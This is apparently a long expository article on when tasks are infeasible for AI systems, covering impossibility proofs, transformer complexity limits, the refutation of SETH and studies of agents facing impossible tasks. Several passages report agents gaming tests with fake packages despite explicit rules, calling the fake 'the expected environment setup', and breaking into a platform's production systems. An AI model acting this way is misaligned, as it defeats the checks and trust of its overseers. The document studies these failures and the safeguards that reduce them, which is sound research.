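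Whether a missing permission makes a task infeasible also depends on what the rules forbid. Matter's agents could make the tests pass by writing a fake package with the right name, which Matter counted as cheating. A more capable agent might break into the server. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents looked for workarounds to tasks that were impossible as configured, and ended up breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a major AI platform. Such access can supply a missing package, but it cannot resolve a contradiction, such as a requirement that 4 equal 5.

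### A survey of impossibility results

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than 40 limits from computer science, mathematics, economics and other fields, and sorts them by the mechanism behind them.

| Mechanism | Where the limit comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No formal system or program can settle every question of a certain kind | The halting problem; Rice's theorem |
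| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data, so more data does not help | Behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants, because a different set of wants, pursued differently, could lead to the same behaviour |
| Induction | Many explanations fit the same limited experience | Averaged evenly over all possible problems, every learning algorithm performs equally well |
| Trade-offs | Several goals cannot all be fully met at once | Arrow's theorem, that no voting system has all of a certain set of desirable properties |
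| Intractability | The answer takes more time, memory or other resources than anyone has | A shallow neural network may have to be enormous to match a small deep one |

They also distinguish limits on formal, symbolic systems from limits on systems that learn from data. Undecidability belongs under deduction, and the sun poems fit under indistinguishability, since the model can't tell the two imaginary users apart. Contradictory requirements are closest to trade-offs. Missing tools don't fit in the table, because lacking a password is a fact about one particular setup and needs no theorem. Intractable tasks are mostly hard rather than infeasible, unless the claim specifies a budget too small for them.

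The survey's list includes Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it, but marks it as unproven. The list also includes a proof that people cannot control advanced AI, but the survey notes that this proof covers only "explicit" control, where the AI takes instructions literally, and only under degenerate conditions. The same proof would show that people cannot control each other or themselves.

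Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can ever obtain a 100% guarantee that an AI system is safe, although probabilistic guarantees are possible. Part of their case rests on Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can recognise harmful behaviour in every program. It may still be possible to prove that one particular program is harmless. Wiles, for example, showed that a search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would never end, even though no procedure can decide whether every program halts. Their stronger reason is that a proof about software that acts in the physical world needs assumptions about that world, and we do not know its axioms.

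### Do agents recognise infeasible tasks?

An agent that meets an infeasible task should ideally notice and say so. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) built FeasiGen to measure how often this happens. The system makes feasible tasks infeasible by removing a necessary tool. They started with 2,327 tasks that limited the agent to a fixed set of tools. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the tasks, and FeasiGen recorded which tools each successful run used. Suppose one run looked up a customer and then took a payment, while another searched the orders and then took a payment. The payment tool is the only one that both runs used, so FeasiGen removes it.

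This produced 1,036 tasks. Even if every successful run had used the removed tool, another tool might have worked in its place, so two people checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. Most of the errors with a known cause occurred because a remaining tool could do the same job. For example, an agent could use a search engine after FeasiGen had removed a dictionary.

Cheng and colleagues then tested nine models: GPT-5.5, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, two versions of DeepSeek-V4 and five of Qwen3.5. The prompt told them to check first whether the task was feasible, to reply "STOP" if a required tool was missing, and not to attempt workarounds. Even so, GPT-5.5 carried on with an average of 23.5% of the infeasible tasks across four benchmarks, and the smallest Qwen model with 73.9%. The rates were often much higher on a benchmark of longer customer-service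 conversations, where one of the DeepSeek models carried on with 99.1%.

Stopping early saves computation. GPT-5.5 used about 6,000 tokens per task when it failed to stop, compared with 1,300 when it stopped early. Across the nine models, runs that failed to stop used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped early. This is a rough measure of the saving because the two averages come from different tasks, and the tasks where a model misses the problem may be longer anyway.

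An agent may also give up on tasks it could have done. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and a model that replied "STOP" to everything would get a perfect score on their main measure. This makes their most impressive result hard to interpret. When one model planned the work and another carried it out, the best pair continued with only 2.6% of the infeasible tasks. But they tested the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so the pairs may just have been more likely to stop on any task.

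Two later papers measured both kinds of error. Biyani and Dvijotham compared their system with a GPT-5.6 Sol judge that read each task five times and took a majority vote. Chandradevan and colleagues had a language model check the search results, and the search tool returned nothing if none of them passed.

| Method | Infeasible tasks it stopped | Feasible tasks it also stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Model as judge, contradictory tests | 60% | 2% |
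| SpecGuard, stopping only for a detected conflict | 57% | 6% |
| SpecGuard, stopping also when the result is inconclusive | about 92% | about 24% |
| Check on search results, first set of questions | 61% | 28% |
| Check on search results, second set of questions | 71% | 36% |

Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise that their system wrongly cleared only 8.1% of the contradictory tasks, against 39.8% for the judge. However, the judge flagged slightly more of them. The system cleared fewer because it answered "inconclusive" for about a third of the tasks, which the judge never did. Whether it is worth stopping for those tasks depends on how much harm an agent could do by going ahead.

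Stronger models are not always better at giving up on questions they cannot answer. With an ordinary search tool, which returns irrelevant passages when it has nothing better, Opus 5.5 answered "don't know" to at most 2% of the unanswerable questions. It answered about half of them wrongly, although the automatic scoring probably counts some acceptable answers as wrong. Chandradevan and colleagues then changed the tool to report when it found no reliable results. This raised the average share of "don't know" answers from 24% to 84% for two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 1.4% to 3.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. An instruction in the system prompt raised the share to 17% for those two.

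Agents can also recognise that a task is infeasible and carry on regardless. Matter added a rule to the prompt of an existing setup agent, SetupX, telling it to report failure rather than write replacements for missing packages. The agent still wrote fake packages in 15 of 24 runs, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. In one log, it quoted the rule and concluded that it should report failure, then reconsidered and wrote the package anyway. In another, it described the fake as "the expected environment setup".

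A direct rule combined with a clear way to stop worked best. Matter built a simpler agent and ran it with Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. Without safeguards, both models cheated in all 16 runs. A prompt that told them to stop and explain what was missing was enough for Luna. With the same prompt, Qwen cheated in only 3 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until the 60-step limit. When Matter added a tool that reported problems and ended the run, neither model cheated, and Qwen reported failure in 15 of 16 runs. On the feasible task, setting up working software, both models still succeeded every time and never used the reporting tool, so the safeguards did not visibly interfere. This was a small student project with two impossible tasks and one feasible one.

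Gomez found a similar result with eight models on solvable tasks with faulty tests. A written policy against cheating, combined with a way to report problems, cut cheating from 23.6% to 5.3% of runs, with no detectable change in how many tasks the models solved. But the effect of safeguards also depends on the surrounding software. When Matter added the successful safeguards to Repo2Run, another existing setup agent, the agent still got the tests to pass in all 16 impossible runs. The cheating stopped only after Matter changed how the agent called its tools and replaced its original prompt, which had put more emphasis on passing the tests.

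## Proofs that one kind of AI system cannot do a task

The halting argument applies to every agent, because every agent is a program. Other proofs rely on a more specific property, such as the number of layers in a transformer, and show that systems with that property cannot do a certain task. Minsky and Papert proved a limit of this kind for one-layer networks, and many readers took it to apply to neural networks in general. People can misread more recent proofs in the same way. The mathematics is usually sound, but the step from the theorem to the claim about AI is often doubtful.

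### One pass through a transformer

In each layer of a transformer, an operation called *attention* lets all positions in the text gather information from other positions at the same time. A small network then processes each position separately. A longer text adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so a model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of work before it produces its next token, whether the text is ten words long or ten thousand.

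William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this into a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass:

1. Assume that for a text of n tokens, the model stores each number with a precision of about log n bits. Real models use a fixed precision, such as 16 bits, so on very long texts the assumption is generous to them.
2. A circuit of fixed depth can then do the work of one layer, where depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The circuit uses *threshold gates*, which output 1 when at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. Its size grows only polynomially with n.
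3. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth. In one pass, then, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that such circuits can solve.

This much is proved, but showing that a particular task lies outside TC⁰ usually requires an unproved assumption. Suppose a text lists n rearrangements of five cups in a row, and the task is to give the final order. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this is one of the hardest problems in the class NC¹, where circuits of two-input gates may get deeper in proportion to log n. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer can track five cups in one pass for every n. (Fixed-depth threshold circuits can track four.) Merrill and Sabharwal also ruled out solving systems of linear equations, assuming that some problems solvable in polynomial time need more than a logarithmic amount of memory. When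 Merrill and Sabharwal wrote, most complexity theorists believed both assumptions, but nobody had proved either.

The words "for every n" also matter. A system can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 shuffles take only ten rounds. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can solve problems like this one if the number of layers grows with log n. A model with dozens of layers could therefore have enough layers for quite long lists, although training might never produce the right weights.

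The main reply is that models do not have to answer in one pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal studied what a transformer can do if it writes intermediate tokens and reads them back. Each token starts a new pass, so the number of rounds is no longer fixed. To track the cups, the model can write down their order after every shuffle, so each step needs only the last order and the next shuffle.

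| Intermediate tokens allowed for a text of n tokens | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Slightly more |
| In proportion to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve while reading the text once, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

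The results in the last two rows depend on small changes to how the model rescales its numbers between layers, and they show only that suitable weights exist. Still, a limit that disappears when the model writes out its reasoning applies only to using the model without written reasoning.

### Computation per token

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base their argument on the number of operations a model performs rather than its number of layers. They report that a small Llama model performs about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt, whatever the prompt asks. For a prompt of N tokens, they estimate about N²d operations, where d is the length of the vectors that represent the tokens. They argue that the model cannot carry out a task that needs more operations than this, so its answer must be a *hallucination*, meaning a plausible but false output. They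 extend the conclusion to agents built on such models.

| Premise | Reply |
|---|---|
| A model does a limited amount of work on a prompt, about N²d operations | This holds for one token. A model that writes T tokens makes at least T passes, so its total work grows with T |
| Some tasks need more operations than this | True. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that extra time lets computers solve extra problems |
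| A model or agent will therefore fail on such tasks | This does not follow for a system that can write more tokens or hand the work to a program |

One of their examples fails even by their own count. They give matrix multiplication as a task that takes n³ operations and is therefore too much for the model. But two n × n matrices contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that lists them has at least 2n² tokens. The model's N²d operations then come to at least 4n⁴d, which is more than n³. Besides, n³ is the number of operations in the schoolbook method, not a lower bound for the task. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow mentions a method that takes roughly n^2.25 operations in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), which lists some of the results that OpenAI released in October.

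Sikka and Sikka anticipate the objection that models can reason at length. They answer that each reasoning step has the same limit as before, and that the number of tokens allowed is far too small for many tasks. The limit on each step is not a problem if the task can be divided into small steps, as any computation on an ordinary computer can. The limit on tokens is real, but it depends on the budget, and a budget like the one for Fermat's Last Theorem allows a great many steps. Code helps even more, because a model can write a short program whose running time does not depend on the computation needed to produce a token. Sikka and Sikka themselves end by mentioning composite systems as a way to ease these limits.

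Some of their examples still hold despite these objections. If a user asks for every string of a given length, the output may be too long for anybody to write. They also argue that an agent cannot check whether a route through many cities is the shortest. No known algorithm does this quickly for every set of cities, so the limit also applies to the software that delivery companies use and is not specific to language models.

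### A world built to prove the model wrong

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use the same method as the halting proof. They treat a model as a program that answers every question, and the world as a function f that gives the right answers. They define a model as hallucinating if, however many examples it has trained on, its answer to at least one question differs from f's.

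The proof lists all the models, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and all the questions. It then picks f to disagree with each model in turn:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 answers | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 answers | 2 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 answers | 8 | 0 | **5** |
| Right answer | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Each right answer here is the number in bold plus 1. Model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 is wrong about question 1, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. To make every model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose a right answer to each question n that differs from the answers of models 0 through n.

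The proof is valid, but its only assumption about language models is that they are programs, so it also applies to calculators, databases and any other AI system. It would be more accurate to say that no computable system can be right about everything in every possible world than to call hallucination an innate limitation of large language models, as the paper's subtitle does.

The worlds in the proof are also unusual, because the right answers depend on the models' outputs. Nothing suggests that the questions people ask are like this. The sum of 3 and 8, for example, is 11 whatever a model answers. Infinitely many errors may also be very rare. If a model erred only on questions longer than a million pages, it would be wrong infinitely often, but no user would notice. Suzuki and colleagues (2025) made this point formally in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

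Another reply concerns the definition of hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any output other than f's answer, including "I don't know". Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, count only plausible falsehoods. They describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program is not very useful, but it never hallucinates in their sense, which shows that hallucination so defined is avoidable.

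Kalai and colleagues prove a limit for *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result is much more informative than the diagonal one because it gives an error rate and identifies which facts are affected. It does not automatically apply to a model with further training, which may learn to abstain.

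They blame much of the remaining problem on scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never costs anything. They suggest telling the model a confidence threshold t and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model whose answer is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, an error costs nine points, and it is better to abstain than to answer at 80% confidence. Whether developers can train models to follow such rules is an empirical matter, and the diagonal argument has no bearing on it.

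### Learning to behave like a person

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by training it on data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample as much error-free data on human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method. She does not even have to match people. Her method only has to find, in polynomial time and with a reasonable chance of success, a program of limited length that predicts human behaviour noticeably better than chance. They prove that this is intractable, as follows:

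1. Take a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of yes-or-no examples. Either some short program predicts all of them, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to find out which. Earlier work by Shuichi Hirahara shows that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for everything in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.
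2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a learning method that works.
3. Give the method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and test the program it produces on fresh examples. If the program beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. If it does not, there is none.
4. This would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. On the standard assumption that even algorithms using random choices cannot do that, the learning method cannot exist.

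In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) objects to the third step of van Rooij and colleagues' proof. The method in step 2 only has to work on human behaviour, but the examples in step 3 can come from any source, including ones designed only to make the problem hard. The proof therefore does not rule out a method that does well on everything people do but fails on these examples. To close the gap, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour can be as hard to learn as the artificial sources.

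That would require a precise definition of "human-like", which nobody has. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would have to deal with *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. A method with the right bias can learn quickly from data that a method with no bias could not learn from.

This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, because no step uses any fact about people. With "human behaviour" replaced by "labels on photographs of cats", the same reasoning would show that learning to recognise cats is intractable, yet software has been able to do this for well over a decade. The failure of the proof leaves open whether training on data can produce human-like AI.

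### Lower bounds that assume a hypothesis

The argument about Dr. Ingenia is an example of *conditional hardness*. It shows that anyone who could do one task quickly could also do a second, and it assumes that nobody can do the second. Researchers have used the same form of argument to set lower limits on the computation needed to run transformers. In October 2026, the assumption behind many of these limits turned out to be false.

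The belief concerned 3-SAT, a problem about variables that can each be true or false. The input is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the question is whether some choice of values meets all of them. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. Fortnow states the two hypotheses in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026):

- The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), from 1999, holds that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps.
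- The *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH) is about k-SAT, where each condition has up to k parts. For every ε > 0, it holds that there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1 − ε)n) steps.

Roughly, according to SETH, trying every choice is close to the best method once the conditions are long enough.

A well-known result limits how fast attention can be computed. For each position, attention takes a list of n *keys* and *values*, one pair per token, and computes a weighted average of the values. The weight for a key k is e^(q·k), where q is the position's *query*, so values whose keys best match the query count most. Comparing n queries with n keys takes n² steps, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of steps. In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song studied whether a faster algorithm is possible. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) restates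 their result. Assuming SETH, there are constants B, C and D such that no algorithm can compute attention with an error of at most n^(−C) in n^(2 − ε) steps, for any fixed ε > 0, when the vectors have D log n coordinates with values up to B√(log n).

The argument from SETH to attention uses an intermediate problem called *orthogonal vectors*. Given two lists of vectors made of 0s and 1s, the task is to find one vector from each list such that the two never have a 1 in the same place. To solve a k-SAT problem with n variables, we split the variables into two halves, each of which can be set in 2^(n/2) ways. For each setting of a half, we write a vector with one coordinate per condition, which is 0 if the setting already meets that condition and 1 if it does not. Two vectors with no shared 1 then give a setting of all n variables that meets every condition. Each list has N = 2^(n/2) vectors,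 so an algorithm that found such a pair in N^(2 − δ) steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^((1 − δ/2)n) steps, which SETH rules out. Further steps turn the vectors into queries and keys, so that an accurate enough attention output reveals whether such a pair exists.

William Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing these hypotheses two years before the refutation and published them unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His first was that many people had worked on the problem without success, which he noted "is not mathematical evidence". He also wished for a result like the Cook–Levin theorem, which ties 3-SAT to every other problem in NP, and doubted that one was possible. A limit derived from ETH therefore looked like a proof that something was infeasible, but it rested partly on a record of failed attempts.

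On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in about

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, and even counts the solutions. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c. This refutes ETH, and SETH along with it, because SETH implies ETH. The day after, Anthropic posted a refutation of its own, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, explains that Anthropic's algorithm rewrites the number of solutions as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, picks a cheap order of evaluation for each term separately, and repeats.

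Nobody will solve 3-SAT faster in practice because of this. The fraction shrinks so slowly that for a million variables, with logarithms to base 2, it is still about 0.97. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best running time just tries every choice unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input.

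### What the lower bounds lose

Alman and Song's proof that SETH implies a limit on attention is still correct. But SETH is false, so the proof is no longer evidence for or against the limit. As Fortnow points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true.

The limit on attention can rest on an assumption other than SETH. Huang and Chen (2026) note in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* that the proof goes through orthogonal vectors, so one can assume directly that orthogonal vectors is hard. That assumption is still open. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would have given a fast algorithm for k-SAT, but Chukhin (2026) explains in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the reduction does not work in the other direction, and nobody knows how to use the new k-SAT algorithms to speed up orthogonal vectors. The limit still has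 weaker support than before, because SETH was one of the reasons for thinking that orthogonal vectors is hard.

Many lower bounds based on ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show this in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* and propose going back to that hypothesis. It rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^(1 − ε)) steps on inputs of length L, for any fixed ε > 0, and the new algorithms are not that fast. For colouring the n points of a network with three colours so that no linked points match, ETH ruled out 2^(o(n)) steps, and the older hypothesis rules out 2^(n^(1 − ε)). The paper mentions a WIRED headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant", and its results are a good reason to reject that claim.

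For some problems, the old limits were wrong. Fischer refuted another popular hypothesis, about finding tightly connected groups in networks whose links each join three or more points. Through known reductions, his algorithm also speeds up problems such as Max-3-SAT, which asks for the choice of values that meets as many conditions as possible. Earlier in October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had refuted two more hypotheses. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. Their algorithm takes n^1.9992. That refutes the hypothesis, which is only about the exponent, but for a billion numbers it saves less than 2% of the time, even if each step takes no longer than before.

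P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, remains open, so the assumption behind the argument of van Rooij and colleagues is neither proved nor refuted. The new algorithms are a long way from settling the question. According to Fortnow, a 3-SAT algorithm would have to take only 2^(n^(o(1))) steps to give subexponential algorithms for all of NP, and OpenAI's is much slower than that. It gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithm takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A proof that P and NP differ also looks distant. One way to prove it is to show that some problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than any polynomial, but Chukhin notes that nobody has proved even that the size must grow faster than in proportion to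 the input.

### Checks to make on a proof

Most of the replies to these arguments come from asking the same few questions.

| Argument | System covered | Worst or typical case | Exact or approximate | Tools | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through a transformer | Fixed number of layers, no intermediate tokens | Worst, over all lengths | Exact | None | For the cups, that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ |
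| Computation per token | A model producing one token | Worst | Exact | None, though the conclusion mentions agents | None for the existence of hard tasks |
| Diagonal argument | Every computable system on the list | Worst, in a world built for the purpose | Exact, with no abstaining | Any | None |
| Learning human behaviour | Any learning method that runs in polynomial time | Worst, over all sources of data | Approximate; must beat chance | Any that run in polynomial time | That randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly |
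| Limit on attention | Any algorithm that computes attention | Worst | Approximate, with a very small error | Not relevant | SETH, now refuted, or the hardness of orthogonal vectors |

A proof covers only the system it describes, which may be a simplified model that nobody uses. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026) gives bounds on how transformers gather information across intermediate tokens when they multiply, but warns that these "do not quantify the reasoning requirements of deployed systems". Adding or replacing parts of a system can also take it outside the proof. For example, the attention limit concerns one operation, so an architecture that replaces attention with an operation that needs less compute does not violate it.

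**Worst or typical case.** A *worst-case* limit means that every method is slow or wrong on some inputs. The inputs that people care about may be much easier. Finding the shortest route is hard in the worst case, yet in 2006 a team led by David Applegate found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no other route was shorter. Proof of a *typical-case* limit would have to specify how inputs arise and show that a large share of them are hard. Guerzhoy asks for such a proof for human behaviour, and Kalai and colleagues provide one for birthdays. Many limits also apply only to inputs beyond some length that the proof does not specify.

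**Exact or approximate.** A proof that attention cannot be computed quickly may hold only for a certain level of accuracy. Alman and Song's limit applies when the error must shrink like n^(−C) as the text length n grows. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* points out that this leaves open whether a fast algorithm could work by giving up some of that accuracy. The size of the vectors' entries and the number of coordinates can matter just as much. Alman and Song also found an accurate algorithm that runs in almost linear time when the entries are small enough. Huang and Chen give one that runs in almost linear time when the vectors have two or three coordinates. With 128 coordinates, a common number in language models, their algorithm takes about n^1.97 steps, so it has almost no advantage over the standard method, which takes about n^2.

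**Tools allowed.** If the limit comes from how the model computes, as with the cups, a tool that computes differently can remove it. A tool doesn't help against the diagonal argument, because a model with a tool is still a program and is therefore also on the list.

When a proof depends on a hypothesis, readers need to know whether that hypothesis has since been disproved. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (September 2026) restates the limit on attention as holding "unless SETH fails", and SETH, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved by the end of October 2026.

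## How success depends on the effort spent

For most tasks, nobody has proved that an AI system must fail. The evidence comes from attempts, which may fail only because too little effort went into them. An agent that fails with one million tokens may succeed with fifty million. To find out whether a task is merely hard, we need to know what kinds of effort are available, what they cost, and how quickly the chance of success rises with spending.

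### Kinds of effort

The table lists the main kinds of effort, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Kind of effort | What changes | Same model? | Same agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | The instructions | Yes | Yes |
| More tokens | The length of one run | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated attempts | The number of runs | Yes | Yes |
| Better scaffold | The tools, memory and surrounding software | Yes | No |
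| Human hints | A person does part of the thinking | Yes | Yes, but it no longer works alone |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights, usually slightly | No | No |
| Training a new model | All of the weights | No | No |
| New research | The way people build models | No | No |

The order is approximate. At list price, the tokens for the first Fermat run would have cost far more than fine-tuning a small model.

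Changing the scaffold produces a different agent, but the model stays the same unless it is fine-tuned. Allowing more tokens or attempts changes neither the agent nor the model, but success under those conditions does not refute a claim about what the same system can do with fewer.

An agent's success is harder to interpret when a human gave it hints. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a transformer to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed on their own and produced solutions that cheated, but one of them, Claude Code, succeeded with human guidance. This shows that Claude Code and an expert can do the task together. How much credit the agent deserves depends on what the expert told it, so a report of such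 a success should include the hints.

### The chance of at least one success

Repeated attempts are the easiest kind of effort to analyse. Suppose that an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

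1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent needs 1/p attempts on average to get its first success. This average, E, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, because the agent always makes a first attempt and, with probability 1 − p, fails and is back where it started. If each attempt costs c, a success costs c/p on average. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, lists this among its metrics as "cost-of-pass".

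Suppose an agent succeeds 2% of the time and each run costs $10. It needs 50 runs on average to succeed once, which cost $500, but there is a 36% chance that all 50 runs fail. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the number of runs k must satisfy 0.98^k ≤ 0.05. This gives k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, so the agent needs 149 runs.

| Runs | Cost | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
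| 1 | $10 | 2% |
| 35 | $350 | 51% |
| 50 | $500 | 64% |
| 149 | $1,490 | 95% |
| 228 | $2,280 | 99% |

Someone who tried this agent once or twice would probably conclude that it could not do the task, although someone with $1,500 to spend would probably get it done.

### Checkers and shared mistakes

This calculation assumes that somebody can recognise a correct answer. Without a checker, about three of the 149 answers will be correct on average, but nobody will know which. Picking one at random gives a 2% chance of being right, the same as running the agent once. Taking the most common answer helps only if right answers agree with one another more often than wrong ones do. METR cites a 2024 study of repeated sampling, which found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of samples grew by a factor of 10,000. But where there was no automatic checker,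 the usual methods of choosing an answer stopped improving after several hundred samples.

A slightly unreliable checker also causes trouble when successes are rare. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 runs of the agent above, it would accept 200 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted answers would be wrong.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) show the value of a checker in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and allowed up to 999 answers in each run. In half of the runs, the model learned after each answer whether it was right. In the other half, it was told only that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the extra answers raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage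 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates what the models achieved without feedback, because a run counted as solved if any of its answers was right, including one the model later replaced with a wrong answer.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but they may all repeat the same mistake. Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 benchmark tasks once and scores 2%. If it has a 2% chance of solving each task, 149 attempts at each would solve about 95 of them. If it always solves the same two tasks and always misreads the other 98 in the same way, 149 attempts at each would still solve two. Either case could produce the 2% score.

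Real benchmarks fall somewhere in between. METR quotes figures showing that AlphaCode, an early program-writing system, solved close to 0% of problems at first, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. If all the problems had been equally difficult for it, a success rate of 15% after 1,000 independent tries would imply nearly 100% after a million. AlphaCode probably fell short of that because the problems differed enormously in difficulty, though it may also have discarded some correct programs when choosing which to submit.

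McFadyen and colleagues found that in runs that failed, models often repeated an answer after being told it was wrong. They stopped a run when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Among the runs that never succeeded even with feedback, this happened in about 86% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and in 99% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs. Separate runs should vary more, since the model cannot see its earlier answers, but they still share the same weights and prompt. If a batch of attempts keeps making one mistake, changing the prompt or the scaffold is probably better than running another batch.

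### Can the cost be predicted?

The formula for repeated attempts needs a value for p, which usually comes from running the agent. Lutati (2025), in *The Agent Capability Problem*, proposes a way to estimate the cost of a task in advance:

C_effective = (I_total / I_s) × C_s

Here I_total is the information needed to identify a solution, I_s is the information gained from each action, and C_s is the cost of an action. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the formula's result exceeds the budget, the agent should reconsider.

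Suppose one of 100 changes to a program introduced a bug. Identifying that change takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information. Testing whether the bug arrived in the first or second half of the remaining changes gives about one bit. At $10 a test, the formula predicts a cost of about $66, and in practice the search takes six or seven tests.

Lutati argues that C_effective is a lower bound on the average cost. There is also an upper bound,

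C_s × (I_total/μ + M₂/μ²),

where μ is the smallest average gain from any action and M₂ is the largest average squared gain. The upper bound is much higher when later actions reveal little.

The idea is sensible, but the theory has serious problems. Lutati formally defines I_total as the uncertainty about whether a candidate is a solution. That is a yes-or-no question, so the total can never exceed one bit. For one faulty change in 100, it is only 0.08 bits, less than a single test would provide. The definition also implies that a very rare solution takes less information to find than a common one, although the paper states the opposite. (Its algorithm uses the uncertainty about which candidate is the solution, as in the example above.)

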